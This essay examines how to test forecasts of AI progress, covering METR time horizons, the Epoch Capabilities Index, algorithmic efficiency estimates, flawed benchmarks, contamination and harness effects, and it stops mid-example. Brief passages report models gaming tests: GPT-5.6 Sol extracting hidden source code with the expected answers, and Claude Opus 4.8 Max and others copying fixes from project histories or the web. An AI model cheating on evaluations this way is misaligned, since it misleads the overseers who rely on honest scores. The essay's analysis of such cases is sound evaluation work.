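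Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a stronger one, makes compute even harder to define. If the small model took 10^24 FLOP to train and its teacher took 10^26, counting the teacher's compute makes the total about a hundred times larger. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the same question about synthetic data and leaves it open. A family of distilled models will look very efficient in Ruan and colleagues' fits, but a developer without access to a strong teacher couldn't expect the same efficiency.

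### Why released models are not a random sample

Seventy-seven models provide much less evidence than 77 independent experiments, because models in one family share most of their data and methods. If errors within a family have a correlation of 0.8, an average over 77 models in 21 families is about as precise as an average over 25 independent models. The problem is worse on leaderboards, where many entries are different post-trained versions of one base model.

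Sharing also makes held-out tests easier. When Ruan and colleagues divided their models by compute, the smallest Llama 2 model fell in the set used for fitting and the larger ones in the test set. Leaving out whole families would better test whether the law applies to a new family. Even then, different families may have trained on much of the same web text, including leaked test questions. Zhang and colleagues looked for leaks by checking whether models released after a 2025 mathematics exam, AIME, did better on it than their scores on an older benchmark implied. With 90 models, they found no clear sign of this (p = 0.15), though they couldn't rule out a modest effect. Anthropic did find rephrased AIME questions and their solutions in the training data of Claude Opus 4.5, despite its attempts to filter them out.

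Companies also choose which models to release. If ten times the compute made no difference, but scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, a company that released the larger model only when it beat an average older one by at least 2 points would show the public an average gain of nearly 4 points. Nobody outside the company would see the three-quarters of attempts that fell short of that threshold. Pimpale and colleagues select again by keeping only record-setting models in the first step of their fit, which makes sense for forecasting records but not for estimating the score that a given amount of compute usually produces.

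### GPT-5 and the limits of causal claims

A forecast can be accurate without the right causal explanation as long as companies keep working in much the same way. But a developer deciding whether to buy ten times more compute needs to know what the extra compute would do if nothing else changed, and released models rarely show that.

Epoch AI argues that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it was better at useful tasks such as coding. Earlier GPT models had each used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the trend. Someone who knew only these two models' compute and scores might conclude that more compute makes models worse, or at least no longer helps.

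Neither conclusion follows, because OpenAI changed the post-training at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that new methods for training reasoning models let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training match the performance of $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old kind. OpenAI then had reasons to stay with a smaller model, since experiments on a large one take longer and competitors were catching up. These numbers are rough, and elsewhere in the article Epoch AI suggests that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less to train than another company's model, Grok 4, which cost about $500 million.

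Outsiders have seen the old post-training on GPT-4.5's large base model and the new post-training on GPT-5's, which was probably smaller. To separate the effect of the base model from that of the post-training, they would also need to see the new post-training on GPT-4.5's base model or the old post-training on GPT-5's. Without that, they can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement came from post-training, how much better GPT-5 would have been with more pretraining, or whether a run of 10^27 FLOP would have been worth the money. OpenAI could find out by combining several base models with several amounts of reinforcement learning, as Shen and colleagues did with small chess models.

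Comparisons within one model family are more informative, because fewer things differ between the models. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* uses the eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months of each other to estimate how much pretraining compute improves benchmark scores. GPT-4.5, which used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, did about as well as that trend predicts, or better. This result is evidence against the idea that pretraining had stopped working, but the comparison assumes that OpenAI's models gain as much from compute as Meta's. In Ruan and colleagues' fits, the slope of capability against compute varied by family, from 0.13 for OPT to 0.58 for CodeLlama.

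Epoch AI's comparison, in which compute fell from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, covers only each model's final training run. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development, which includes experiments, was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Unless OpenAI publishes the training compute of both models, outsiders can only check that prediction against another estimate.

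## Testing forecasts of progress over calendar time

To predict progress across the whole field, forecasters usually plot the best models' results against their release dates and extend the line. Unlike a scaling law, such a trend mixes the effects of compute, methods and companies' release decisions.

Suppose a model's capability depends on its effective compute, meaning its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If compute grows fourfold each year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. Progress would follow the same line if compute grew twelvefold and methods didn't improve, so a correct forecast doesn't show which factor drove progress. The difference matters when one of the growth rates changes. If compute stopped growing but efficiency kept improving at the same rate, progress would slow to 44% of its old rate (log 3 divided by log 12), and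 the trend would break even though the scaling law still held.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. Length means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI spends, which is usually several times shorter. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts. These professionals know little about each project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours.

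Each model attempts each task several times. METR then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task of length t:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h/4^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, because its β is low.

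Because of the shape of the fitted curve, better results can lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length.

To get the trend, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, using models that set a record. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted a possible acceleration from 2024. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 and estimated the doubling time again:

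| Models released since | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The starting year affects the estimated doubling time more than the change of suite does. A forecaster who quotes "the METR trend" without giving a starting year can choose between doubling times that differ by a factor of two.

### Testing the doubling time

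GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a horizon of 214 minutes on the new suite. If the horizon doubles every 207 days, roughly the long-run pace, the best model on 5 February 2026 should have a horizon of about 6.6 hours. If it doubles every 89 days, the horizon should be about 14.7 hours. Opus 4.6 came out that day with a horizon of 12 hours, which is closer to the second prediction.

This is weak evidence, mainly because the starting value is so uncertain. GPT-5's 95% interval runs from 117 to 480 minutes, which is two doublings. Starting from 480 minutes, the slow rate also predicts 14.7 hours. Both predictions fall within Opus 4.6's own interval, which runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

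These intervals somewhat overstate the problem, because both models attempted the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, both horizons will be too high, and part of the error cancels in their ratio. METR may therefore be able to tell two models apart even when their intervals overlap, as those for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet do. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes that overlap on the grounds that the newer model was obviously better, but a task-by-task comparison would be a better test of whether METR can distinguish them.

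Even the point estimates depend on METR's choice of tasks, and a few tasks can change which hypothesis they support. Without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, close to the slow prediction. Most of the drop comes from a few optimization problems in RE-Bench, on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems, so the higher figure may be legitimate.

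METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, between the 214-minute and 12-hour estimates. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Forecasters in August 2025 did not have the 214-minute figure, because METR's published value for GPT-5 was then about 138 minutes. Starting from 138 minutes, the two rates predict 4.2 and 9.5 hours, both below the measured 12 hours.

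The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is expected, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change how fast they double. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For example, if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

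A doubling of the time horizon may also reflect a larger gain in ability at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated how hard tasks are for AI separately from how long they take people. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through this easier range between 2023 and the end of 2024, which would have looked like an acceleration even if their ability had grown steadily. But this can't fully explain the acceleration, because growth was also fast above 30 minutes. The record went from one hour to 12 between early 2025 and early 2026, doubling about every three months.

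### The end of the task suite

METR can only measure a model's horizon well if the suite contains tasks that the model fails. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them; the other lengths are estimates. No task is longer than 30 hours. Only five tasks run for 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR has warned that values over 16 hours are unreliable since May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of 16 hours or above.

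Cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also made its time horizon hard to estimate, because the result depends on how the cheating is scored. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). Discarding them gives 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

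Extending the trend from Opus 4.6 to 26 June 2026, when METR published these results, gives predictions of 19 hours at the slow rate and 36 at the fast one. The lowest of the three values is below both predictions and the other two are above both, so whether the model fell short of the trend or exceeded it depends on how cheating is treated. METR considers none of the three values robust. It used other benchmarks and the long-term trend in capabilities to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. Using the trend this way may be sensible for assessing risk, but an estimate checked against the trend can't then serve as evidence for it.

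METR's later work relies less on the old suite. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to speed up the training of a small language model and judging a dataset of conceptual arguments. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new plot includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models remain weaker where success requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

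A time horizon measured on the new tasks therefore shouldn't simply be added to the old trend line. METR would need to run some older models on the new tasks too. Anyone registering a forecast now should specify the version of the task suite and how cheating will be scored.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To combine many benchmarks in one index, Epoch AI fits a curve much like METR's, but estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the scores instead of from human times:

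score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A benchmark that is too hard for old models can share a scale with one that is too easy for new models, as long as some models in between have been tested on both. The size of a point is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets GPT-5 at 150.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI claims that the best score on the index rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. This implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Epoch AI used data up to December 2025, so later models provide a fair test. Starting from GPT-5's score in August 2025, the faster rate predicts a best score of about 166 in September 2026, and the slower rate predicts about 158. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month.

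This supports the faster rate much better than the METR comparison did, because the predictions are further apart relative to the likely error and the record came after the claim. There is no sign of a second acceleration. Epoch AI's later estimate, 14 points a year since September 2024, is also close to the original 15. The claim is weaker on the rate before 2024. GPT-4 was a large jump in March 2023 and nothing clearly beat it for about a year, so a line that starts with GPT-4 will look slow at first.

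The two measures agree fairly well. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The horizon would then double every four months at 15 points a year, and every seven or eight months at 8 points a year. But the rule is based on models that METR had measured, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

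Whether progress is accelerating also depends on the scale used to measure it. A steady gain of 15 points a year is a straight line on the index but exponential growth in the time horizon, measured in hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal-sized units like degrees Celsius, so none can settle whether "true" capability is speeding up. A forecaster can therefore test whether the index or the time horizon is accelerating, but has to say which.

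### How many models a change of slope takes

The usual test fits two lines that meet at the date of the supposed change and checks whether their slopes differ by more than the scatter explains. GPT-5's interval implies a typical error of about half a doubling for each model. If n models are spread evenly over T years, the error in the fitted slope is roughly proportional to 1/(T√n), so doubling the period reduces the error as much as quadrupling the number of models.

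The table gives the number of models needed for an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level. These numbers apply when the forecaster knows the old rate exactly and the errors are independent.

| Time since the change | Doubling time falls from 7 months to 3 | Doubling time falls from 4 months to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 16 models | About 90 |
| 9 months | 6 | 40 |
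| 12 months | 2 | 22 |
| 18 months | 2 | 9 |

METR's trend in January 2026 rested on 11 record-setting models released over almost three years. That is enough to detect a large change after a year, but not a small one. Real tests need more models than the table suggests, because you can't estimate scatter from two points and models tested on the same tasks share errors. A forecaster who searches for the date with the largest change should require a difference of about three standard errors instead of two, since a search will usually find an apparent change even if the trend is steady. Fixing the date first and waiting for new models, as in the test of Epoch AI's claim, avoids this problem.

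Gradual acceleration is harder to detect. Suppose the doubling time is four months now and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. After a year the horizon has doubled 3.4 times instead of 3, a difference smaller than the error in a single measurement. After two years it has doubled 8.7 times instead of 6, a difference that would be obvious. METR prefers an exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date). That fit is a good reason to use the exponential as the baseline, but it doesn't rule out a slow change since then.

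A jump can also look like a change of slope. After a jump, progress continues at the old rate from a higher level, so the two can only be told apart once several more models have appeared. This problem arose in November 2026, when METR published a study of Anthropic based on internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos Preview based on public models alone, but the unreleased models that followed make a change of slope more likely. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

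It is clearer that progress accelerated than why. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it stresses that this number is very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in compute isn't responsible. Naam replies that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR also acknowledges that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Another year of growth in the index at the new rate would not necessarily show which of these explanations is right.

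### How dated forecasts scored

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made unusually specific predictions, including a score of 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that month that the best score was about 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario appeared. The best score had therefore risen about half as much as predicted.

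In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its 2025 predictions the same way and estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event the scenario places two years after publication would happen after about three. This assumes a constant pace, which is doubtful for a scenario whose main claim is that AI will speed up its own development.

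The grade also depends on when the forecast is checked. The scenario's accelerating curve reached an 80% time horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes in August, and Opus 4.6's was about 70 minutes in February. But Naam gives Mythos Preview, measured soon afterwards, a horizon of four hours, so a prediction that looked badly wrong in February came true a few months late. On another measure, the scenario was too slow. According to thezvi, METR's estimate of a twofold speedup at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario.

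Naam mainly objects that these forecasts track the wrong quantity. He estimates from data the companies published about their own research that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark trends imply horizons 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some of that gap comes from how task length is defined, because an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times faster than METR's newcomers. The rest is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a forecast of what AI can do in a real job.

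Naam also argues that performance on real tasks is improving much more slowly than forecast, which is harder to establish. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Their success rate on tasks of four to eight hours was 35% in October, so the horizon at 23% success more than doubled in seven months. Naam looks at the horizon at 80% success, which grew more slowly between June and October. The tasks may also have changed, since researchers tend to hand over harder work as their agents get better.

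Panels of forecasters have tended to underestimate progress on AI benchmarks. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' Brier score (here the squared error) was therefore 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

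One surprise doesn't prove that 8.6% was a bad estimate, because events with that probability should happen about one time in twelve. Forecasts on many questions would normally show whether a panel's probabilities are accurate, but AI benchmark scores tend to rise together. If progress is faster than expected in one year, the panel's forecasts will probably be too low on ten benchmarks at once, which is closer to one mistake than to ten.

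The institute now surveys a standing panel, and reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median date was 2050 among the panel's experts and 2047 among its superforecasters. Nobody will be able to check those dates for a long time. The panel's record of underestimating benchmark progress is some reason to expect AGI earlier, but only if the benchmarks measure the abilities that AI still lacks.

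## Keeping a test valid when models, benchmarks and methods change

Testing a forecast about AI can take months or years. In the meantime, developers change how they train models, and the people who run benchmarks correct the questions or change the software used to run them. Any of these changes can make a good forecast look wrong or a bad one look right.

### Better training recipes

A better recipe reaches the same loss with less compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, describe the improvement with a compute-equivalent gain, f(C). The new recipe needs only C/f(C) of compute to match what the old one does with C. Suppose the reducible loss is k·C^(−α) with the old recipe and k′·C^(−α′) with the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

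f(C) = (k/k′)^(1/α′) · C^(1−α/α′)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every size. On logarithmic axes the curve has shifted, and a developer can measure the shift with small runs. If the new exponent is larger, the curve has tilted and the gain grows with compute. Suppose two recipes do equally well in a small run, but α is 0.15 for the old one and 0.17 for the new one. If the old recipe is then given 300 times the compute, the new one can match it with about half as much.

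Gundlach and colleagues found both patterns. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older architecture that processes text one token at a time. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. But when they undid four of the main improvements made to transformers since 2017, the slope hardly changed. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates the gain from the transformer at 10 to 50 times at large scale, and notes that some improvements only help in large models.

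Equivalent compute is convenient because it puts every improvement in the same unit, but developers can't multiply separately measured gains to find their combined effect. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the product of the individual gains was 21.7, while all the changes together gave only 7.9. A reduction in arithmetic also may not reduce training time by the same factor. Hall reports that Marin's mixture-of-experts recipe had a theoretical speedup of 6.7 times but was only 3.6 times faster on the chips the project used.

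### Why estimates of yearly progress range from 3 to 60 times

Forecasts of the field often multiply the growth of compute by a yearly rate of algorithmic progress, which is how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate this rate from a capability scale built out of benchmark scores. They assume that a model's capability is

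capability = k·ln(compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the methods. They first estimate k from families of models that share a recipe, and get 0.168 on average. They then find that b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The weak point is k. It is in the denominator of an exponent, so a small change in k changes the answer a lot. The answer is about 4 times a year with k from the Llama 2 models (0.20), and about 20 with k from Llama 3.1 (0.12). Each family had only four models. Ho and colleagues give a full range of 1 to 50.

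| Estimate | Models | What it measures | Yearly reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Known improvements to pretraining, starting from LSTMs | 2.1 times |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' 2024 paper | 2012–2023 | Pretraining | About 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, to 2025 | Benchmark capability | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best methods, to 2025 | Benchmark capability | 9 times (3 to 40) |
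| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Catching up with earlier models, including post-training | 16 to 60 times |

The highest estimates of algorithmic progress come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which fits a line through the models that needed the least training compute for their capability. Much of the difference from older estimates comes from what the measure includes. Post-training and reasoning can raise scores a lot for little training compute, and the measure doesn't count the extra compute a reasoning model uses to answer. If newer models have seen more of the benchmark questions, that will also look like algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change an estimate almost tenfold, and that most of the progress may come from better data.

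The measured rate of efficiency progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers without improving the recipe. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the models' efficiency relative to LSTMs would still grow by 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute. The models would stay about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate relative to that baseline would be zero.

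This affects forecasts of what happens if compute stops growing. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the progress they could account for, on a logarithmic scale, to the move to transformers and the Chinchilla balance of parameters and text, two changes whose value depends on scale. If that is right, slower growth in compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress, and a forecaster who treats compute and methods as independent would overestimate future gains from methods. Their own transformers had at most 29 million parameters, though, so the 88% depends on a very long extrapolation.

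Because the range is so wide, a forecast should include the rate it assumes. Over two years, a rate of 3 multiplies effective compute by 9 and a rate of 60 multiplies it by 3,600, so a forecaster who can choose the rate after seeing the result can explain almost any outcome.

### When a miss refutes the law

If a developer changes the training recipe and the large run misses its forecast, the miss may be mostly due to the change rather than to a flaw in the scaling law. The developer can check this by training a few small models with the new recipe and comparing the gain over the old one at each size.

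| Situation | What the miss means |
|---|---|
| The recipe stayed the same | The formula or its constants were wrong |
| The recipe changed, and the gain is the same in small runs and the large one | The curve shifted, and the old law may still describe the old recipe |
| The recipe changed, and the gain is much larger or smaller in the large run | Either the new recipe tilted the curve or the old law was already wrong at that size |
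| The forecast was for the best model in the field by some date | The forecast was wrong, because it covered changes of method too |

In the third case the developer needs a larger run with the old recipe, because small runs cannot separate the two explanations. A larger run is expensive, so it is better to hold the recipe fixed or to build a new ladder before the large run, as Marin did for its mixture-of-experts models.

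Reasoning models are an example of the last case. Ho and colleagues extended the capability trend from the start of September 2024 and found that it would have slightly underpredicted capability over the following year. Every model that set a new record in that year was a reasoning model, and nobody learned anything new from the forecast's error about how loss falls with pretraining compute.

A change in recipe is easier to detect with many models. Zhang and colleagues suggest tracking how many new models beat their capability boundary, the score that 98% of models with the same compute should stay below. If the boundary still holds, about four of 200 independent new models should beat it, and the chance that ten or more do is less than 1%. If too many beat it, Zhang and colleagues would refit the boundary. Refitting is sensible for planning, but the old boundary has still failed, and the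 new one needs to be tested on models released after the refit.

### Flawed benchmarks

Each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified gives the model a bug report and the project's code, and a fix counts only if it passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws. In about a third of the audited problems, the tests rejected correct fixes because they required a detail specific to the original fix. For example, one test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentioned. In nearly a fifth, the tests checked for changes that the bug report didn't describe.

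About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed, so a model that failed all of them would score at most 84%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, or 485 problems, so it must have solved at least 67 of the flawed ones. It may have guessed what the hidden tests required, or it may have seen the original fixes during training. Either way, anyone who forecast when models would reach 90% was partly forecasting something other than programming ability.

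OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. AI agents supervised by researchers found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* put the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15% to 24%.

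Some of the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro are too easy, so we can't conclude that the highest honest score is 70%. The engineers found that the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks was tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, while the agents put this at 4.1%. Overly strict tests lower scores and weak ones raise them, so a forecaster can't correct for these flaws without knowing which tasks have which.

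Epoch AI repaired its own benchmark, FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June, which fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Scores rose for all models, but their ranking stayed broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

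Correcting a benchmark can make progress appear to speed up. If a trend line uses scores from the original version up to May and from the corrected version starting in June, the jump between them looks like progress. The best remedy is to run the old models on the corrected version and redraw the whole line, as Epoch AI did for a selection of notable models. If nobody has rerun the old models, comparing only rankings is safer than comparing scores, but it can't test a forecast of a score.

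### Contamination

Benchmark questions taken from public sources often end up in training data. OpenAI tested this on SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per problem. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them referred to the release notes of a later version of the software. These cases are good evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but they don't show how much this raised the models' scores.

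A model can also look up the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Hyrax (2026) describes an experiment by Cursor, the maker of a programming tool. Claude Opus 4.8 Max had found the fix in the history or on the web for 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor blocked both sources, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

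That drop is much smaller than you would expect from the 63%. Copied fixes accounted for about 55 points of the first score, but the score fell by only 14 points, so the model could probably solve about three-quarters of those tasks without copying. Counting copied answers is therefore a poor way to estimate the effect of contamination, and rerunning the test with the answers out of reach is better.

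Blocking access doesn't help if the answers were in the training data. To check for this, the tester can compare the model's scores on problems published before its training data ended with its scores on later ones. A lower score on the later problems is a warning sign, but those problems may be harder, so the tester should also give both groups to an older model that could have seen neither. Zhang and colleagues used a similar approach to search for leaked AIME questions, but it can't detect a leak of the older mathematics test they used for comparison, because every model came out after that test.

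### Two harnesses, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules a player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of scores for the model, published on the same day in September 2026. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensing long histories.

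| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A forecast of 70% for that month's best score would have been 7 points too high on one harness and 30 points too low on the other. The first harness compares models under equal conditions, and the second measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports scores from both.

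Mixing scores from different harnesses produces a false trend. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%, and many people compared this with the new model's 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the right comparison is with the new model's 62.7%. The increase from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large.

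A forecaster can't correct for a change of harness by adding the same number of points to every model's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that similar changes raised Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The old harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to keep working out the game again. Sol gained 25 points, compared with Astra's 37 on a somewhat different set of games.

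The forecast should fix the harness and the budget. FrontierMath's published rules are a good example: they give the exact prompt, a limit of a million tokens, the version of each software library and a time limit of 30 seconds for each piece of code. A forecaster also has to specify whether the model has internet access, how many attempts it gets and what reasoning effort it uses. Anyone who wants to predict what models can do with the best available tools should register that as a second forecast.

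The tester then has to check that the harness works. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety says it ran models since GPT-4o in one framework, after first reproducing a score that OpenAI had reported. It also documented the hardware. If a harness changes during the forecast period, as Epoch AI's did for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, the tester should keep the old version available and run at least a few models on both.

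Published scores can also change. According to TNW, OpenAI changed five numbers in its announcement of Astra after the launch, and the published hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. A forecast should name the source of the score and the date on which it will be read.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can't distinguish them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. That tier has 41 private problems, so a much better model could solve at most one more.

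Whether a benchmark is saturated can depend on the harness. On ARC-AGI-3, raising Astra's reasoning from none to maximum adds only 2 points with the Provider Adapter harness but 27 with the Standard one, so the Provider Adapter scores are almost no use for measuring how much reasoning helps.

Saturation makes some forecasts too easy to satisfy. If the best score is already 97%, a forecast of at least 95% next year will almost certainly come true whether progress speeds up or stops. Forecasters can guard against this by stating that a score will count as a test of the trend only if it falls within a certain range, perhaps 10% to 90%. The lower limit matters too, because Ho and colleagues think they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, which hardly any models do well on yet.

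### Linking two versions of a benchmark

When a benchmark changes, the simplest way to keep a forecast testable is to score it on anchor items, the questions that are identical in both versions. FrontierMath has 203 of them. The forecaster needs the old models' results on those questions alone and has to recalculate the forecast for them, because these questions may be easier or harder than the rest.

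If nobody has published question-level results, researchers can link scores on the two versions using models tested on both. Ho and colleagues use the curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the logit of a score, ln(score/(1 − score)), equals the benchmark's slope times the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, or slope × (capability − difficulty). They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and fixed the scale by giving one benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

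Here is an invented example with two versions. Version 1 has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so a model's capability is just the logit of its score on that version. Three models have taken both:

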